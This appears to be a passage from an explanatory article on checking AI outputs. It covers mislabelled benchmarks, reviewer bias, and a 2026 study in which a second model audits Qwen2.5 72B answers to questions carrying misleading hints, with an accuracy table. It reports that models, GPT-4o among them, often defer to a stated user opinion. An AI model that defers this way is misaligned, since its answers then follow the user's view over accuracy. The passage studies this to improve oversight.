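Reference labels that look authoritative can also be wrong. When Farahat read the job postings that the model seemed to have wrongly flagged as remote, 86 percent were remote according to their text. The error was in the benchmark, which relied on a field that employers had filled in.

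What reviewers see can also influence them. One person judged whether jobs were remote, and the slope relating those judgments to pay was about three times as steep when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. Farahat calls this difference suggestive rather than conclusive, but hiding such information takes little effort. People who check an AI judge therefore shouldn't see its verdict or the name of the model that wrote the answer.

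### Having a second model review the first

*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human reviewer with another AI model. The first model, Qwen2.5 72B, answered multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint. The hint stated the user's opinion, added irrelevant information, or claimed that most people or experts preferred a certain option. A second model then read the question along with Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. It received no warning about the bias.

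According to the paper's introduction, the best single auditor raised accuracy from 0.822 to 0.844. In the detailed results, average accuracy is lower but rises more, from 0.776 to 0.824. The table gives these detailed results, with 200 questions for each kind of hint.

| Auditor | Average accuracy alone | Average accuracy when auditing Qwen | When auditing answers to questions with a user's opinion |
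|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | | 0.776 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o | 0.780 | 0.824 | 0.640 |
| GLM-5 | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.890 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.710 | 0.620 | 0.690 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.886 | 0.605 | 0.715 |

Three of the five auditors lowered the average. Kimi was the best model when it answered alone but the worst when it audited Qwen, possibly because reading Qwen's reasoning misled it. If so, that is another reason for reviewers to form their own judgment before reading someone else's.

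Wang and colleagues then chose the auditor according to the type of hint. GPT-4o reviewed three types, and GLM-5 reviewed the questions that stated a user's opinion. On a separate set of test questions, accuracy was 0.884 with this method, compared with 0.805 without an audit and 0.824 with GPT-4o as the only auditor. All the improvement over GPT-4o alone came from the user-opinion questions, where accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.87.

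This method requires knowing which bias is present, which was easy here because the researchers had inserted it. It also requires questions with known answers to show which auditor works. When Wang and colleagues ignored those results and chose auditors by their standalone accuracy and their difference from Qwen, the rule picked Kimi every time and accuracy fell to 0.660. Kimi's own average of 0.886 suggests that replacing Qwen would have worked about as well as adding a carefully chosen auditor, but Wang and colleagues are considering a developer who can't replace the first model, for example because of cost or a contract.

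A second model is least useful when it shares the first one's weakness. GPT-4o often deferred to the user's opinion when it answered alone, and it couldn't improve Qwen's answers to those questions. The drop from 0.655 to 0.640 could be due to chance.

Choosing an auditor from another family might reduce this risk, but the evidence is weak. In the only same-family test, Qwen2.5 72B reviewed a smaller Qwen model, and the pair averaged 0.807. That was better than four of the five auditors from other families, but the results aren't directly comparable because the first model was different.

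Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. Suppose two models each give the wrong verdict on 20 percent of answers, and people settle every disagreement. If the models' errors are independent, they disagree on 32 percent of answers, and 4 percent of the final verdicts are wrong. If three quarters of each model's errors are shared, they disagree on 10 percent, but 15 percent of the final verdicts are wrong. The second pair needs fewer human checks and looks more reliable because its models agree more often. A random check of 100 verdicts on which the models agree would find about 17 errors for the second pair and 6 for the first.
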